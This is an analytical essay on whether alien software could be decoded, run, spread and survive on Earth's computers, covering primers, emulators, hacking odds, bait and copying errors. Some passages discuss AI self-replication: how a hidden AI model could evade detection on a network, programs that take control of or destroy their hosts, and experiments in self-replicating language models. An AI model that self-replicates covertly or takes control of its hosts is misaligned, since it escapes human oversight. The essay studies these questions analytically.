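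The Weird Things blog post *seti's search for alien artificial intelligence* raises the more basic objection that alien computers may not use binary code or logic gates, and that even two programs on the same computer can't exchange data without agreed standards. This is a serious problem for software that has to run unaided on whatever machine receives it. It matters less if the hosts read the message first, because they can follow rules written in binary even if their own computers don't use it.

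### Learning symbols from arithmetic

A primer can also start from arithmetic and do without pictures. Busch and Reddick tested this in a blind trial. Busch wrote a message of about 75 kilobits in blocks of eight base-four digits, where each block stood for a number, an operation, a thing or a bracket. Reddick, a physicist, had to read it without knowing the code. Busch repeated the contents about three times on average, but Reddick received the message with the first 10 to 20 per cent missing, as if a telescope had picked it up partway through, and about 2 per cent of the rest lost.

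She worked mostly with pencil and paper. Two blocks were far more common than any others and appeared almost equally often. They often stood side by side in one order but never in the other, so she deduced that they were closing and opening brackets. Inside the brackets, one block often appeared between two identical numbers, so it meant "equals", and another appeared between different numbers and meant "does not equal". From there she worked out the arithmetical operations and π, then physical constants, atoms and molecules, and finally a description of the Sun and its planets. She decoded the message accurately in about twelve hours. Five undergraduates tried the same message for up to an hour each. Three found the brackets, and two of them also worked out "equals", "does not equal" and the notation for integers.

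Reddick had some help. Busch had warned her that the code was not a picture grid like those of earlier messages, she already knew what the Sun is made of, and she recognised the formulae for water and oxygen. She found the move from mathematics to physics the hardest part. This is encouraging for a software probe, because a sender can define a computer in mathematics alone. Busch's message included variables, with statements that gave x a value and then used it, but no program for Reddick to run.

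### Lincos and CosmicOS

Hans Freudenthal's Lincos, the artificial language discussed at Byurakan, also begins with arithmetic and then uses it to teach words for behaviour. Two characters, Ha and Hb, discuss mathematics. One sets a problem, the other answers, and the first approves or disapproves, so a reader who can check the answer can work out which word means "good".

After coming across Freudenthal's book, Paul Fitzpatrick wondered what conversations about programs could communicate, and he created CosmicOS, a message of 272,615 symbols. It covers mathematics and logic, the elements of programming, logic circuits with a program to evaluate them, an emulator for a cut-down version of the Java virtual machine (an imaginary computer on which Java programs run), and a tiny game that runs on it. CosmicOS therefore has everything Turchin's message needs except the beacon and the bait, and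 it doesn't use photographs.

The notation is sparse. An example in CosmicOS (2014) starts with (= 20 (+ 5 15)), which means that 20 equals 5 plus 15. Fitzpatrick sends this as (2 20 (10 5 15)). The first number in any list refers to a place in memory, and here place 2 holds the test for equality and place 10 holds addition. A reader has to discover that the 2 and the 10 are names while the 20 is a quantity. CosmicOS's *Sending the lambda calculus into deep space* explains that a reader can work this out by studying the details of a piece of code, or by treating it as a black box and learning from examples what it does.

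CosmicOS uses four symbols, so each takes two bits, and the whole message is about 68 kilobytes. Sending it at Turchin's 100 bits a second would take an hour and a half, compared with two and a half years for a gigabyte payload, so a sender could make the primer many times longer and repeat it often.

### A three-line program and a one-page computer

Suppose a message describes another two-box machine, this one with only three commands. Each command is a pair of numbers, and the second number identifies the box it applies to.

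- 1 n: double the number in box n.
- 2 n: take one from box n.
- 3 n: if box n holds zero, stop; if not, go back to the first line.

The program 1 2, 2 1, 3 1 doubles box 2 once for every unit in box 1. A stranger has no list of the commands in English, but the sender can show what each box holds after each line of a sample run.

| Line | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 1 |
| 1 2 | 3 | 2 |
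| 2 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 1 | 0 | 8 |

The first time the pair 1 2 appears, box 2 goes from 1 to 2, which could mean "add one" or "double". The second time, box 2 goes from 2 to 4, which rules out "add one" but also fits "raise 2 to the power of the number in the box". The third time, it goes from 4 to 8. The power rule would have given 16, so doubling is the simplest rule left. The pair 3 1 never changes a box, but each time it appears, the run returns to the top, until box 1 reaches zero. Once readers know the commands, they can recognise a long string of such pairs without results as a program, and they run it by filling in the missing results.

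The sample run never shows what happens when the machine takes one from a box that already holds zero. If the box stays at zero, a run that starts with zero in box 1 doubles box 2 once and stops, but if the box goes to minus one, the same run never stops.

*The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015* (Nguyen and Kay, 2015) discusses how people could run today's software centuries or millennia from now. It proposes preserving the software with the specification of an imaginary computer, Chifir, simple enough that a reader could build an emulator for it in an afternoon. The programmer Sitaker (2018, *Bootstrapping instruction set*) built the processor part of Chifir in 32 minutes and 71 lines of code, and the screen in another 28 minutes. An earlier scheme, the Universal Virtual Computer, took several dozen pages to specify, and Nguyen and Kay estimated that it would probably take several weeks to build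 (quoted on DSHR's Blog, 2016).

But Sitaker found that the specification has no test cases and doesn't define what happens when a program divides by zero or uses a memory address that doesn't exist. Sitaker's first test program, a single instruction long, had a bug and exposed another in the emulator. Neither a reader in the far future nor a host on another planet would have a working Chifir to compare with, so a primer would need sample runs that cover the edge cases.

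Sitaker also lists the wasteful length of the instructions as a fault, but it might help a stranger. Each instruction takes 128 bits, and 32 of them hold the command number, although only 16 commands exist. If the commands are numbered 0 to 15, 28 of those 32 bits are always zero. A block of zeros every 128 bits would reveal the length of an instruction, much as the rows of the Arecibo picture reveal its width.

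Cuneiforth, a later project, recreates the exercise as a puzzle. The player extracts a page of instructions from a disk image, builds the emulator it describes and uses it to start a working programming system. However, both Sitaker and the player can read English. Chifir shows that a computer needs little explanation when writer and reader share a language, but a primer must be written for a reader who shares no language with the writer.

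### What the invariance theorem settles

A sender doesn't know what computers the hosts will have, and might worry that a short program for one machine would be hugely long for another. The invariance theorem of Kolmogorov complexity limits that difference. Let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer U produce the output x. For any other universal computer V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

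K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an emulator of V, written for U, with length c. Putting it in front of the shortest program that makes V produce x gives a program that makes U produce x. The shortest program for U is therefore at most c longer than the shortest program for V. The same argument works with U and V exchanged, so changing the computer never changes the shortest length by more than the length of an emulator.

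A translator can add very little to a large payload. Sitaker's 71 lines probably come to about 3 kilobytes, or 24,000 bits, which is one part in 330,000 of a gigabyte. Gurzadyan concludes in *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox* that a recipient could recover a system from a compressed string almost regardless of the computer, and that a compact enough string could restore all terrestrial life. But the theorem puts no limit on c, the translator's length, so some pairs of computers could need a translator longer than the payload. Even a 24,000-bit translator would be 14 times as long as the Arecibo message, so the theorem can't settle which layout of a message that short is the simplest.

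More importantly, the theorem shows that a translator exists but doesn't give the hosts any way to find it. There are 2^24,000 strings of 24,000 bits, a number with more than 7,000 digits, so nobody could try them all. A primer helps by splitting the search into small pieces that the reader can check separately. Suppose each of Chifir's 16 commands had 1,000 plausible meanings. Testing them one command at a time would take at most 16,000 trials, while testing every combination would take up to 10^48. Gurzadyan's compressed string has no pieces that can be checked separately, and without a primer it would look like noise.

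### Tests with many readers

In 1962, Frank Drake tested an early version of the Arecibo message on nine colleagues who had attended a SETI conference with him. According to Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, only one replied, with a string of bits that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass. He had evidently worked out that the message was a picture, but Drake received the first proper solution about a year later, from an electronics engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur code-breakers.

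Heller's own test, the SETI Decrypt Challenge, was much larger. In April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 bits on social media and asked six questions about the imaginary senders, such as their height and lifespan. The only prime factors of 1,902,341 are 7, 359 and 757, and the bits formed seven pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. The first page was a frame, the second counted from 0 to 756, the third listed primes, and the last four were pictures with numbers above them for size and time. Heller's unit of length was about 2.5 times the standard Planck length, but most solvers still got the scale right because the message included its wavelength in that unit.

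By the deadline in June, Heller had 66 correct solutions from 71 people, two of them high-school students. About half had worked independently, and the others had used public discussions and spoilers. Most submissions made before a spoiler appeared on Reddit on 7 May were wrong. Heller also published hints, including that the message was an image, and people could tell from the questions what to look for. He notes that a real message might have no single correct interpretation.

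To read the message in *A Sign in Space*, people had to run a simulation as well as arrange pixels. The artist Daniela de Paulis arranged for a European spacecraft orbiting Mars to send the message to Earth in May 2023, and three observatories received it. About 5,000 volunteers extracted it from the raw radio data in ten days, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). It looked like scattered white dots, and people proposed hundreds of readings, including Braille, Morse code and origami, according to ESA's *To Mars and back*. Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli found the solution in June 2024. Ken treated the dots as the starting state of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to simple rules. Galaxus reports that after thousands of hours of simulation work, he and Keli saw the dots form five clusters, which they recognised as amino acids.

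Of these tests, this one was the most like a software probe, because the readers had to run the message before they could see the picture. Decoding took a year, compared with Reddick's twelve hours, but de Paulis wasn't trying to make it as easy as possible. In Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone*, she said she wanted to encourage multiple interpretations, and people still disagree about what the amino acids mean. That disagreement would matter less for a software probe, because an emulator gives the same output whatever its users think the program is for.

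### Human writers and human readers

Everyone who wrote or read these messages was human. Heller thinks a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because it would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently. This matters most for pictures. Reddick found a pictorial Cosmic Call message trivial because she only had to adjust the width of a window on her screen until the image appeared. That tells us little about a reader without human eyesight. The Chaffins' answer also depended on training, since the SETI Institute describes the image as a standard molecular diagram. The problem is smaller for arithmetic and sample runs, because a reader can check a guess against further examples without sharing the writer's senses. But brackets and equations are still human conventions, and Reddick had known them since school.

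Ancient scripts show that a shared biology isn't enough either. Zenil and Uthamacumaran applied their methods to several undeciphered records, including the Phaistos Disc from Bronze Age Crete and the Rongorongo tablets of Rapa Nui. They found statistical traces of how the signs were organised but did not recover their meaning. When they hid where some cords attached on khipu, the knotted cords of the Andes, their method placed 8.75 per cent of them correctly, against 7.87 per cent expected by chance. The makers of these records had human eyes and brains, but they weren't writing for strangers and supplied no primer. The successes in the SETI tests therefore owe a good deal to deliberate design, though such design might not be enough for non-human readers.

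Fitzpatrick intended CosmicOS mainly as a challenge for artificial intelligence, but testing it on today's language models would help only partly. They are trained on human writing, so they would start with much the same background knowledge as Reddick.

Turchin expects an experienced sender to have overcome the problem, because a civilisation that had succeeded many times would know what typical hosts understand. Copying might also help, because any copy that a host sends onward carries a primer that at least one group of strangers has managed to read. The first sender would have to launch a primer that only its own kind had tested.

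## How the software could come to run on an unfamiliar computer

After reading a program, the host still has to run it. If the sender instead broke into the host's computers, the host wouldn't have to read the program and the sender wouldn't have to write a primer, but the sender would have to know those computers in detail.

### What a virus has to match

Every computer design gives its own meanings to patterns of bits. On the three-command machine described earlier, command 1 doubled the number in a box and command 2 subtracted one from it, but the designer could just as well have numbered them the other way round. The program 1 2, 2 1, 3 1, which doubled box 2 three times and stopped, would then double box 1 on every pass and never stop, because box 1 would never reach zero.

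A virus also has to match the host computer's operating system, the software through which other programs reach the files and the network. Without that match, it could calculate but not reach either. And it needs a flaw that makes the computer treat incoming data as commands, but such a flaw may exist only in certain versions of one program. A blog post, *Little green hackers* (2005), reduces these requirements to two conditions: the virus must be in a form the machine can execute, and something must execute it. The post adds that people would have to run an alien virus knowingly. That goes too far, since viruses on Earth spread because their victims don't know they are running them.

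### Carrigan and his critics

When Carrigan raised his worry, a harmful signal could have reached many computers. According to the SETI League, millions of personal computers had been processing data from the Arecibo telescope since 1999 for a project called SETI@home. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan (2004) acknowledged the main objection, which was that some people thought the "idiosyncratic computer logic and code" of terrestrial machines made an impenetrable firewall. He didn't regard the matter as settled and suggested ways to probe the argument.

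Turchin says programmers gave him two reasons to doubt that software could run on a computer unfamiliar to its makers. The first was that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory. This is the weaker reason, because the flaws that viruses exploit are places where that separation fails. The second was that programming languages are unique products of human technology, so nobody could guess their structure without having seen them.

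In his second paper, from 2006, Carrigan replied that an attack might do its damage before the receivers noticed it, as already happens with hackers on Earth, and that they might have no chance to turn off the power. He also argued, in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, that a message could easily be so large that its intent would not be apparent. Neither point explains how the sender would guess the code. Hackers on Earth know the machines they attack, and a large message is harder to inspect but no easier to execute.

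Both points are much stronger for another scenario in the same paper, in which an open message supplies software that nobody can understand, or instructions for building a device to handle a message that nobody can read. People would be invited to run the software or build the device themselves, so the objection about unique code doesn't apply. But the virus scenario got the attention, and most critics responded to that one. Sample (2005), in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, told Guardian readers that Earth's computers were wide open to attack by little green men.

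Shostak answered, in SC World's *ET could hack internet*, that radio searches average the signal over time and so lose any detailed content. This protects astronomers only until they find a signal, because they would soon want equipment that recorded every bit. The security company F-Secure raised a problem for the sender that better receiving equipment wouldn't remove. Suppose aliens 25 light-years away had picked up television from Earth in 1980 and replied at once with a virus. It would have arrived in 2005, designed from information that left Earth in 1955. When a message arrives, the sender's knowledge of the host is out of date by two years for every light-year between them.

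### Guessing without an answer

The defence is strong even if a virus has to get only 40 bits right. If the sender has no idea what those bits are, there are 2^40 possibilities to try, or about 10^12. At 1,000 bits per attempt and 100 bits a second, sending them all would take about 350,000 years. A real virus would surely depend on more than 40 bits, which are only enough to store five letters of ordinary text.

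A faster transmitter, sending a million bits a second, would finish the same 40-bit search in 35 years, but every further unknown bit doubles the time, so 60 bits would take 36 million years. The hosts would replace their computers long before a slow search had finished, and the sender would not know when to start again. Electricity is a smaller problem. With the 100-metre dishes assumed earlier, the electricity to try every 40-bit possibility over 10 light-years would cost a little under 400 million dollars.

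Leech made a more detailed estimate in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, which the SETI League put on its website in 2005. He generously assumed that the sender knows its victims use binary and group their bits in eights (which he considers almost entirely a cultural accident), and knows that radio-astronomy software with a familiar type of flaw will receive the signal. Even so, he put the chance that one attempt would seize control of that software at about 10^-17, equivalent to guessing 56 bits correctly. Sending every variation of even the shortest attempts he considered would take some 80 million years at 10 kilobytes a second.

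Seizing control would achieve nothing unless the attempt also contained a working program in the host's instruction set. Leech assumed that the sender would fill 800 bytes at random and calculated overall odds of 1 in 10^2008, though his own assumptions give about 1 in 10^1935. A sensible sender would not write a program at random. The figure of 10^-17 also depends on round numbers that he chose for the sake of argument.

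Leech's point about feedback doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Attackers on Earth study the target program or watch how it reacts when they try things. A sender light-years away can do neither, so a nearly right guess is no more useful than a completely wrong one. Leech was amused to find that this makes obscurity a good defence, since he and other security specialists normally think little of it.

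If the sender received feedback after each attempt on whether one particular bit was right, it could work out the bits one at a time, in 40 attempts. At a distance of 10 light-years, each answer would take 20 years to arrive, so the search would last 800 years instead of 350,000.

### What two strangers can achieve

Juba and Sudan (2007) expressed the importance of feedback mathematically in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, using an extraterrestrial called Alice and a terrestrial called Bob who have no language in common. If Alice had the meanings of "left" and "right" swapped, along with those of every other word that depends on them, the two could have a sensible conversation without ever noticing. Juba and Sudan therefore ask whether talking to Alice lets Bob achieve a goal, rather than whether he has understood her. The goal they choose is solving a problem that is too hard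 for his own computer.

Alice counts as helpful if Bob could get his answers through some efficient way of talking to her, whatever either of them has said before. Bob doesn't know what that way is, so he tries one possible interpreter after another, each a program that turns his questions into messages to Alice and her messages into answers. He gives each interpreter a limited time and checks the answers by using it to ask Alice follow-up questions that are very likely to expose a false answer. If the answers fail, he moves on to the next interpreter.

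Juba and Sudan prove that this method works for every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. The method works for them because Bob can check what Alice tells him. For any problem outside the class, where he can't, Juba and Sudan prove that every possible Bob will fail with some helpful Alice.

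*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) extended the result to goals other than calculation, such as getting an unfamiliar printer to print a page. Under some technical conditions, Bob can achieve a goal without a common language if and only if he has a suitable way to verify success. A program that is already running somewhere and can detect the effects of its actions may be able to do this, but a signal that gets no feedback cannot.

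Even with feedback, the method is slow. Bob's search time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest interpreter that works, and Juba and Sudan prove that no cleverer Bob can avoid this in general, unless problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are easy. For example, each Alice in a large family might ignore any message that doesn't begin with her own k-bit password. Each wrong guess then rules out only one of the 2^k possible passwords. For a 40-bit password, that is about 10^12 possibilities, the same number as before.

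In a break-in, the sender is in Bob's position and the host computer is in Alice's. The sender's task may be harder than Bob's, because a real computer may not be helpful in the sense the theorem requires. A failed attempt could crash the computer or alert its owners, and the computer would then respond differently to the next attempt, or not at all.

The theorem about passwords assumes that Bob has no idea which Alice he is facing. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, acknowledge that inefficiency is a principal criticism of their earlier work, and they try to address it by using what each side expects of the other. A sender with good expectations could try the most likely computers first. If it had given the host's actual design a probability of one in a thousand, it would reach that design within its first thousand attempts. A civilisation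 that had examined many others' computers might have such expectations. Humanity has seen only its own, so we do not know whether independently invented computers would be similar enough for this approach to work.

### Getting around the guess

A Bracewell probe could learn about its hosts from their broadcasts, and it would get answers quickly. From the distance of the Moon, a radio reply takes less than three seconds, so a search that determined 40 bits one at a time would finish in under ten minutes, even at 100 bits a second.

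Real computers seldom show which part of a guess was right, though. The craft would also need considerable intelligence to interpret what it overheard, so it would have to carry a heavy computer that still worked after the wait. A craft that carries only a memory could not test guesses or listen. McConnell treats an inscribed-matter probe as the extreme case of a slow link, since its finders may have no way to contact the sender.

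The hosts might also run foreign instructions themselves without thinking of them as a program. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, give the example of TeX, a typesetting system in which an author describes an equation with typed commands and a computer draws it. TeX is a programming language that can in principle carry out any computation, so opening a document written in it means running a program. They point out that people could print a simple picture like Heller's and study it on paper, but that studying large technical diagrams and algorithms without a computer would be impractical.

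Compression makes it much harder for the hosts to avoid running the sender's code on a computer. McConnell gives the example of the Blue Marble photograph of Earth, which takes up 27 megabytes in raw form and 0.4 megabytes after heavy compression that loses some detail. It would be nearly impossible to guess how to unpack the smaller version, so he expects senders to include a program that does it. *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* adds that data probably moves much faster inside a computer than between stars, which favours sending something compact that expands on arrival. The hosts could hardly follow a decompression program by hand, since a billion steps at one step a second would take 32 years.

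Of the two examples, the decompression program would be more useful to a sender than the TeX document. TeX is a human invention, and aliens who had never seen it could not write a harmful TeX document, just as they could not write a harmful program for a laptop. But if the message itself teaches the language of the decompression program, the sender doesn't have to guess anything about the hosts' computers, because the hosts build the interpreter that translates the program. They would then be running the sender's software themselves, even if they thought they were only opening a picture. The program could calculate and produce output, but it could reach files or networks only if the hosts gave it access or their interpreter contained a flaw.

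### Running the program by choice

Hosts who knowingly accept an invitation can emulate the computer that the message describes instead of building it. Turchin expects them to do this on a modern machine at trillions of operations a second, fast enough for even a very complex program.

That is too optimistic for the simplest computers he has in mind. A Turing machine reads its memory from a tape, one symbol at a time, and has to move along the tape step by step to reach anything stored elsewhere. With a gigabyte on the tape, going from one end to the other takes 8 billion moves. The moves have to happen in order, so they can't be divided among many processors, and a processor making a billion moves a second would need 8 seconds for one trip. A mind that had to look things up billions of times, at several seconds each, would make almost no progress. Turchin mentions that the primitive computer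 could produce the description of a faster one, which would then run the main program. A sender would almost certainly have to include this extra stage or describe a better computer from the beginning.

The sender has no feedback here either, but the hosts do, because they can check each guess against the primer's next example. The hosts are now in Bob's position in Juba and Sudan's theory. Juba and Sudan suggest how a one-way message could include its own test. Alice sends a puzzle and, some time later, the solution with all the working. Bob can't compress her message much until the solution arrives, but then he can reproduce all of it from the puzzle and the solution alone. He learns from this that the message isn't random, that it contains a hard problem, and that Alice can explain the answer.

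Such a test can show that the hosts have built the emulator correctly, but not what the program is for. McConnell notes that people can run an image viewer without knowing how image compression works, and the hosts could likewise run an alien program without understanding it. A gigabyte of code in 128-bit instructions like Chifir's would contain over 60 million of them, so someone who spent a minute studying each would need about 120 years.

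### What the bait requires

The hosts would also need a reason to run the software. Turchin describes four kinds of bait, which he calls cons, though he accepts that any of the offers could be genuine. The four kinds require very different amounts of knowledge about the hosts.

The simplest offer is to connect the hosts to a galactic network, since anyone who has built a receiver and deciphered a message clearly wants to know what others are sending. In Turchin's version, the message contains only instructions for building a more powerful receiver with computers in it. He also imagines hosts who believe they have intercepted somebody else's correspondence, in which case the sender can rely on their curiosity without offering anything.

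To offer help, the sender needs some idea of what the hosts lack. Turchin's examples are medicine and energy. Energy is a safe choice because every civilisation uses it, but some may not have diseases, or may not mind them as people do. The hosts also have to understand the offer, and a primer that teaches arithmetic and logic gates would not teach them a word for illness. Including a sample of the help might work better than promising it. The message could contain solutions to hard mathematical problems, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, which the hosts could check by multiplying. The sender could provide these without knowing anything about the hosts' bodies or society. People might well trust the sender as a result, although the solutions would prove only that it is good at mathematics.

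A promise of power over other recipients works only if the recipients are divided. On a planet like Earth, the sender might get the same result without promising anything. Turchin describes a country that has received a message from the Andromeda galaxy and swears not to run any code it contains. Other countries can't be sure that it will keep its word, so they hurry to build their own radio telescopes.

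A warning about a hostile civilisation is the hardest kind of message for the sender to convey and for the hosts to accept. It must describe a third party, the danger it poses and an alliance against it, which is far beyond anything the solvers of the SETI tests had to read. The hosts must then fear an unseen enemy more than they distrust the sender.

Hippke and Learned imagine an invitation that avoids most of these difficulties. The senders say they are friends and have attached a galactic library, an artificial intelligence that will quickly learn the hosts' language and answer their questions. The message then has to explain only how to start the program, which can then learn what its hosts want. Minsky's envoy worked in the same way.

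The bait only has to persuade one group to run the software. McConnell expects that anyone with an internet connection will be able to work on a message, and notes that individuals and small teams created many of today's most popular programming languages. If 10,000 groups had a copy and each independently had a one in a thousand chance of running it, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. If only one group had a copy, that chance would be 99.9 per cent. The groups would not really be independent, since a frightening discovery by one could put off the rest, but the calculation shows that even a weak temptation could be enough once a message is public.

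An invitation is the only credible route for a signal or for a craft that carries only a memory. A break-in is conceivable for a craft that has a working computer and has studied its hosts for years, although such a craft could also communicate with them openly, as Bracewell intended. A program that the hosts have chosen to run would be in much the same position as that craft, because it could observe their responses and try again within seconds. An invitation might therefore lead to a break-in that no signal could have achieved alone.

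## Whether the software could survive in its host and stay intact

Once the hosts have started the program, it has to keep running, or at least stay in storage, until copies have left for other stars. Sending a gigabyte to each of a thousand stars in turn over the radio link described earlier, at a million bits a second, would take about three months. If the hosts first have to build a large transmitter, the wait could last decades.

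### What upkeep requires

To keep running, the program needs memory, electricity, processor time, and new hardware whenever the old wears out or the hosts replace it. A server on Earth usually stays in service for about five years, so a program would have to move about twenty times to last a century. Storing the program is cheap, since even a terabyte fits on one ordinary disk. Running it costs more, because a server that can hold a trillion-parameter model draws about 10 kilowatts when busy, or nearly 9,000 dollars of electricity a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Hosts might therefore keep a dormant copy for a long time, as people keep old files, but the program can't transmit anything while it is dormant.

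The software will keep getting these resources only if its hosts find it useful, fail to notice it, or have lost control to it.

Some programs have lasted a long time because they were useful. IBM's current mainframes can still run programs from the 1960s, because customers who depended on those programs kept buying machines that could run them. Alien hosts would stop supporting the software once they found something better or had learned everything it could teach them. They may also keep the part they value and delete the part that sends copies, in which case the program could last for centuries without spreading further.

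Hiding is difficult for a program that arrived by invitation, because the hosts know about at least one copy. It would have to put others where nobody looks, and large programs are conspicuous. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks that sending 100 GB across a company's network for every newly hacked computer would almost certainly expose an AI model. A gigabyte would be easier to hide, since it crosses a fast office network in about eight seconds. But even a well-hidden program is lost when the hosts replace its machine, unless somebody happens to copy it to the new one. It also can't easily use a large transmitter in secret. Fast transmission takes megawatts, and although slow transmission takes little more than a kilowatt, which might escape attention, a 100-metre dish would have to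 follow the same star for two and a half years.

A program that controlled its hosts could make them maintain it until they regained control or a war or disaster wrecked the industry that supplied it. If it destroyed its hosts, as Moravec's program did, it would have to run that industry itself. Most power stations would soon stop without operators, and the computers would fail within years. Even Borgue and Hein's partly self-replicating probe carries microchips made at home, and this program would have nobody at home to supply them. It would need robots able to do all the work the hosts had done, which would make it similar to a von Neumann probe, except that its factory would already exist.

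### Copying errors

Engineers commonly accept one wrong bit in 10¹² on a fast network link. At that rate, a one-gigabyte program would pick up an average of 0.008 errors per copy (8 × 10⁹ bits × 10⁻¹²), or about one every 125 generations. The chance of making 125 successive copies without an error is about 37 per cent. A one-terabyte program would pick up about eight errors per copy.

Majority voting, which Messerschmitt proposed for the radio link, almost eliminates these errors. If each generation makes three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong at the same position is about 3 × (10⁻¹²)² = 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Over 8 billion bits, the expected number of errors falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one error in about 40 trillion generations. This assumes that errors occur independently in the three copies, but a fault in the voting program could put the same error in all of them. A checksum, a short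 number calculated from all the bits, can also detect damage. With a good 256-bit checksum, a damaged copy has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing by accident.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes a 1,791-byte program, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, that trains a small language model to write out the same program. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 contained uncorrected errors, and none could reproduce. One, for example, saved its trained model under the wrong name, so the next step couldn't find it.

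Errors like that end one branch of the family, so only errors that do no immediate harm accumulate. When Hintze added comments, text that the computer copies but never runs, one offspring had "evs." in place of "ever" and passed the change to all 20 of its own offspring. In a software probe, errors could build up the same way in instructions that seldom run, including any that protect its makers.

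Perfect copying also has a drawback, because evolution requires variation, as Hintze points out. Software that corrects every copying error can't adapt by natural selection, and Dyson expected the most widespread digital organisms to be those that adapt to new environments. An intelligent program could still learn from one host and pass on what it had learned.

### Kowald's error catastrophe

Physical replicators are harder to keep accurate than software. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares them to living cells. Cells make proteins using ribosomes, which are themselves partly protein, so a ribosome that makes mistakes builds worse ribosomes. If accuracy is above a critical level, the error rate stabilizes; otherwise, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, an outcome called an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above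 the critical level.

Kowald argues that von Neumann probes would not. In what he calls a toy model, the nth generation works at a fraction S of the original standard and takes T years to replicate:

S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

q is the fraction of function that survives each replication, S_d is the level of function at which replication fails, and k sets the speed of replication. Kowald assumes that each replication loses 5 per cent of function, that replication fails when function falls to 10 per cent of its original level, and that the first replication takes 500 years. By the twentieth generation, the probes have 36 per cent of their original function and need more than 1,600 years to replicate. Replication stops after 45 generations. If stars are 5 light-years apart and probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years,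 take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light-years.

The collapse follows from setting q below 1. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid it, so his argument depends on them not wanting to. Higher accuracy takes more inspection machinery and more time, and he expects makers who live for a few thousand years at most to prefer quick results from nearby stars. That may be true of most civilisations, but his explanation for the absence of probes works only if it is true of practically all of them.

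Kowald's argument applies poorly to code. The deterioration, Kowald notes, would happen even if every bit in the probe's computers stayed correct. It comes from a trade-off between accuracy and speed that software hardly faces. A laptop can calculate the checksum of a gigabyte in a few seconds, and two spare copies fit on a cheap memory card, so a designer in a hurry would have no reason to leave out error correction. The argument does apply to a program that has destroyed its hosts, because its robots would have to keep making good robots and chips indefinitely.

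### Why translation is harder than copying

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI agent as having replicated only if its model weights (the numbers that training produces), its application code and its runtime environment (the supporting software a program needs to run) are all working on another machine. The runtime environment can usually be downloaded on Earth, but alien hosts would have to build it from the primer.

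A checksum can't show that the hosts have built the emulator correctly. For example, the sample run of the three-command machine left open whether an empty box can fall below zero. An emulator built on the wrong guess would reproduce the whole sample run, but it could run forever where the sender's machine would stop, even if every bit of the program was correct. If the hosts instead rewrite the program for their own computers, the checksum is useless, because even a correct translation has different bits.

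No general test can determine whether two programs behave identically. Such a test would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop, and no procedure can do that for every program. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could write a second program that runs P silently and then prints 1, and use the test to compare it with a program that runs forever and prints nothing. The two behave identically exactly when P never stops. The hosts cannot try every input either. A routine that takes just two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

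Particular translations can still be proved correct, and an emulator leaves much less to prove. If it carries out each of the sender's commands correctly, every program for the sender's machine will give the right results on it. Chifir has 16 commands, while a gigabyte of code for it would have over 60 million instructions. But an emulator is slow, since it may take ten or more steps per command. Hosts who wanted the program to run faster would have to translate its instructions directly, with many more chances of a mistake.

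Whether the software stays intact also depends on which version each host sends on. If each civilisation sent only its own translation, mistakes would accumulate, and later hosts would have no original to compare with. Kowald's arithmetic would then apply to software, and a loss of 5 per cent per move would end the line after 45 hosts. If each civilisation instead forwards the original bits and primer, the next one starts from the same text without inheriting its predecessors' mistakes. Von Neumann's constructor likewise copied its description without interpreting it. Anything the program learned on the way would have to travel as an addition to the original.

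An AI that could not move its weights to the hosts' machines might try to teach a new model there. Hintze tested this kind of teaching with Qwen3-0.6B, a small pre-trained language model. The new model copied the replicating program almost exactly but learned only part of what its parent knew, and teaching it took billions of tokens (fragments of text) and days of computing.

### Worms on Earth

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another over a network. The first, Creeper, was an experiment by the programmer Bob Thomas in 1971. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message inviting people to catch it. It could run only on PDP-10 computers with the TENEX operating system. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that also copied itself, and a program called Reaper to remove Creeper.

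The Morris worm, which the student Robert Morris released in November 1988, is usually said to have infected about 10 per cent of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though that figure began as a rough guess. It carried separate versions for two kinds of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, and did not infect any others. Morris meant to limit the number of copies on each machine, but the limit was too weak. Copies built up until the computers became very slow, so administrators noticed within hours and removed most of the copies within days.

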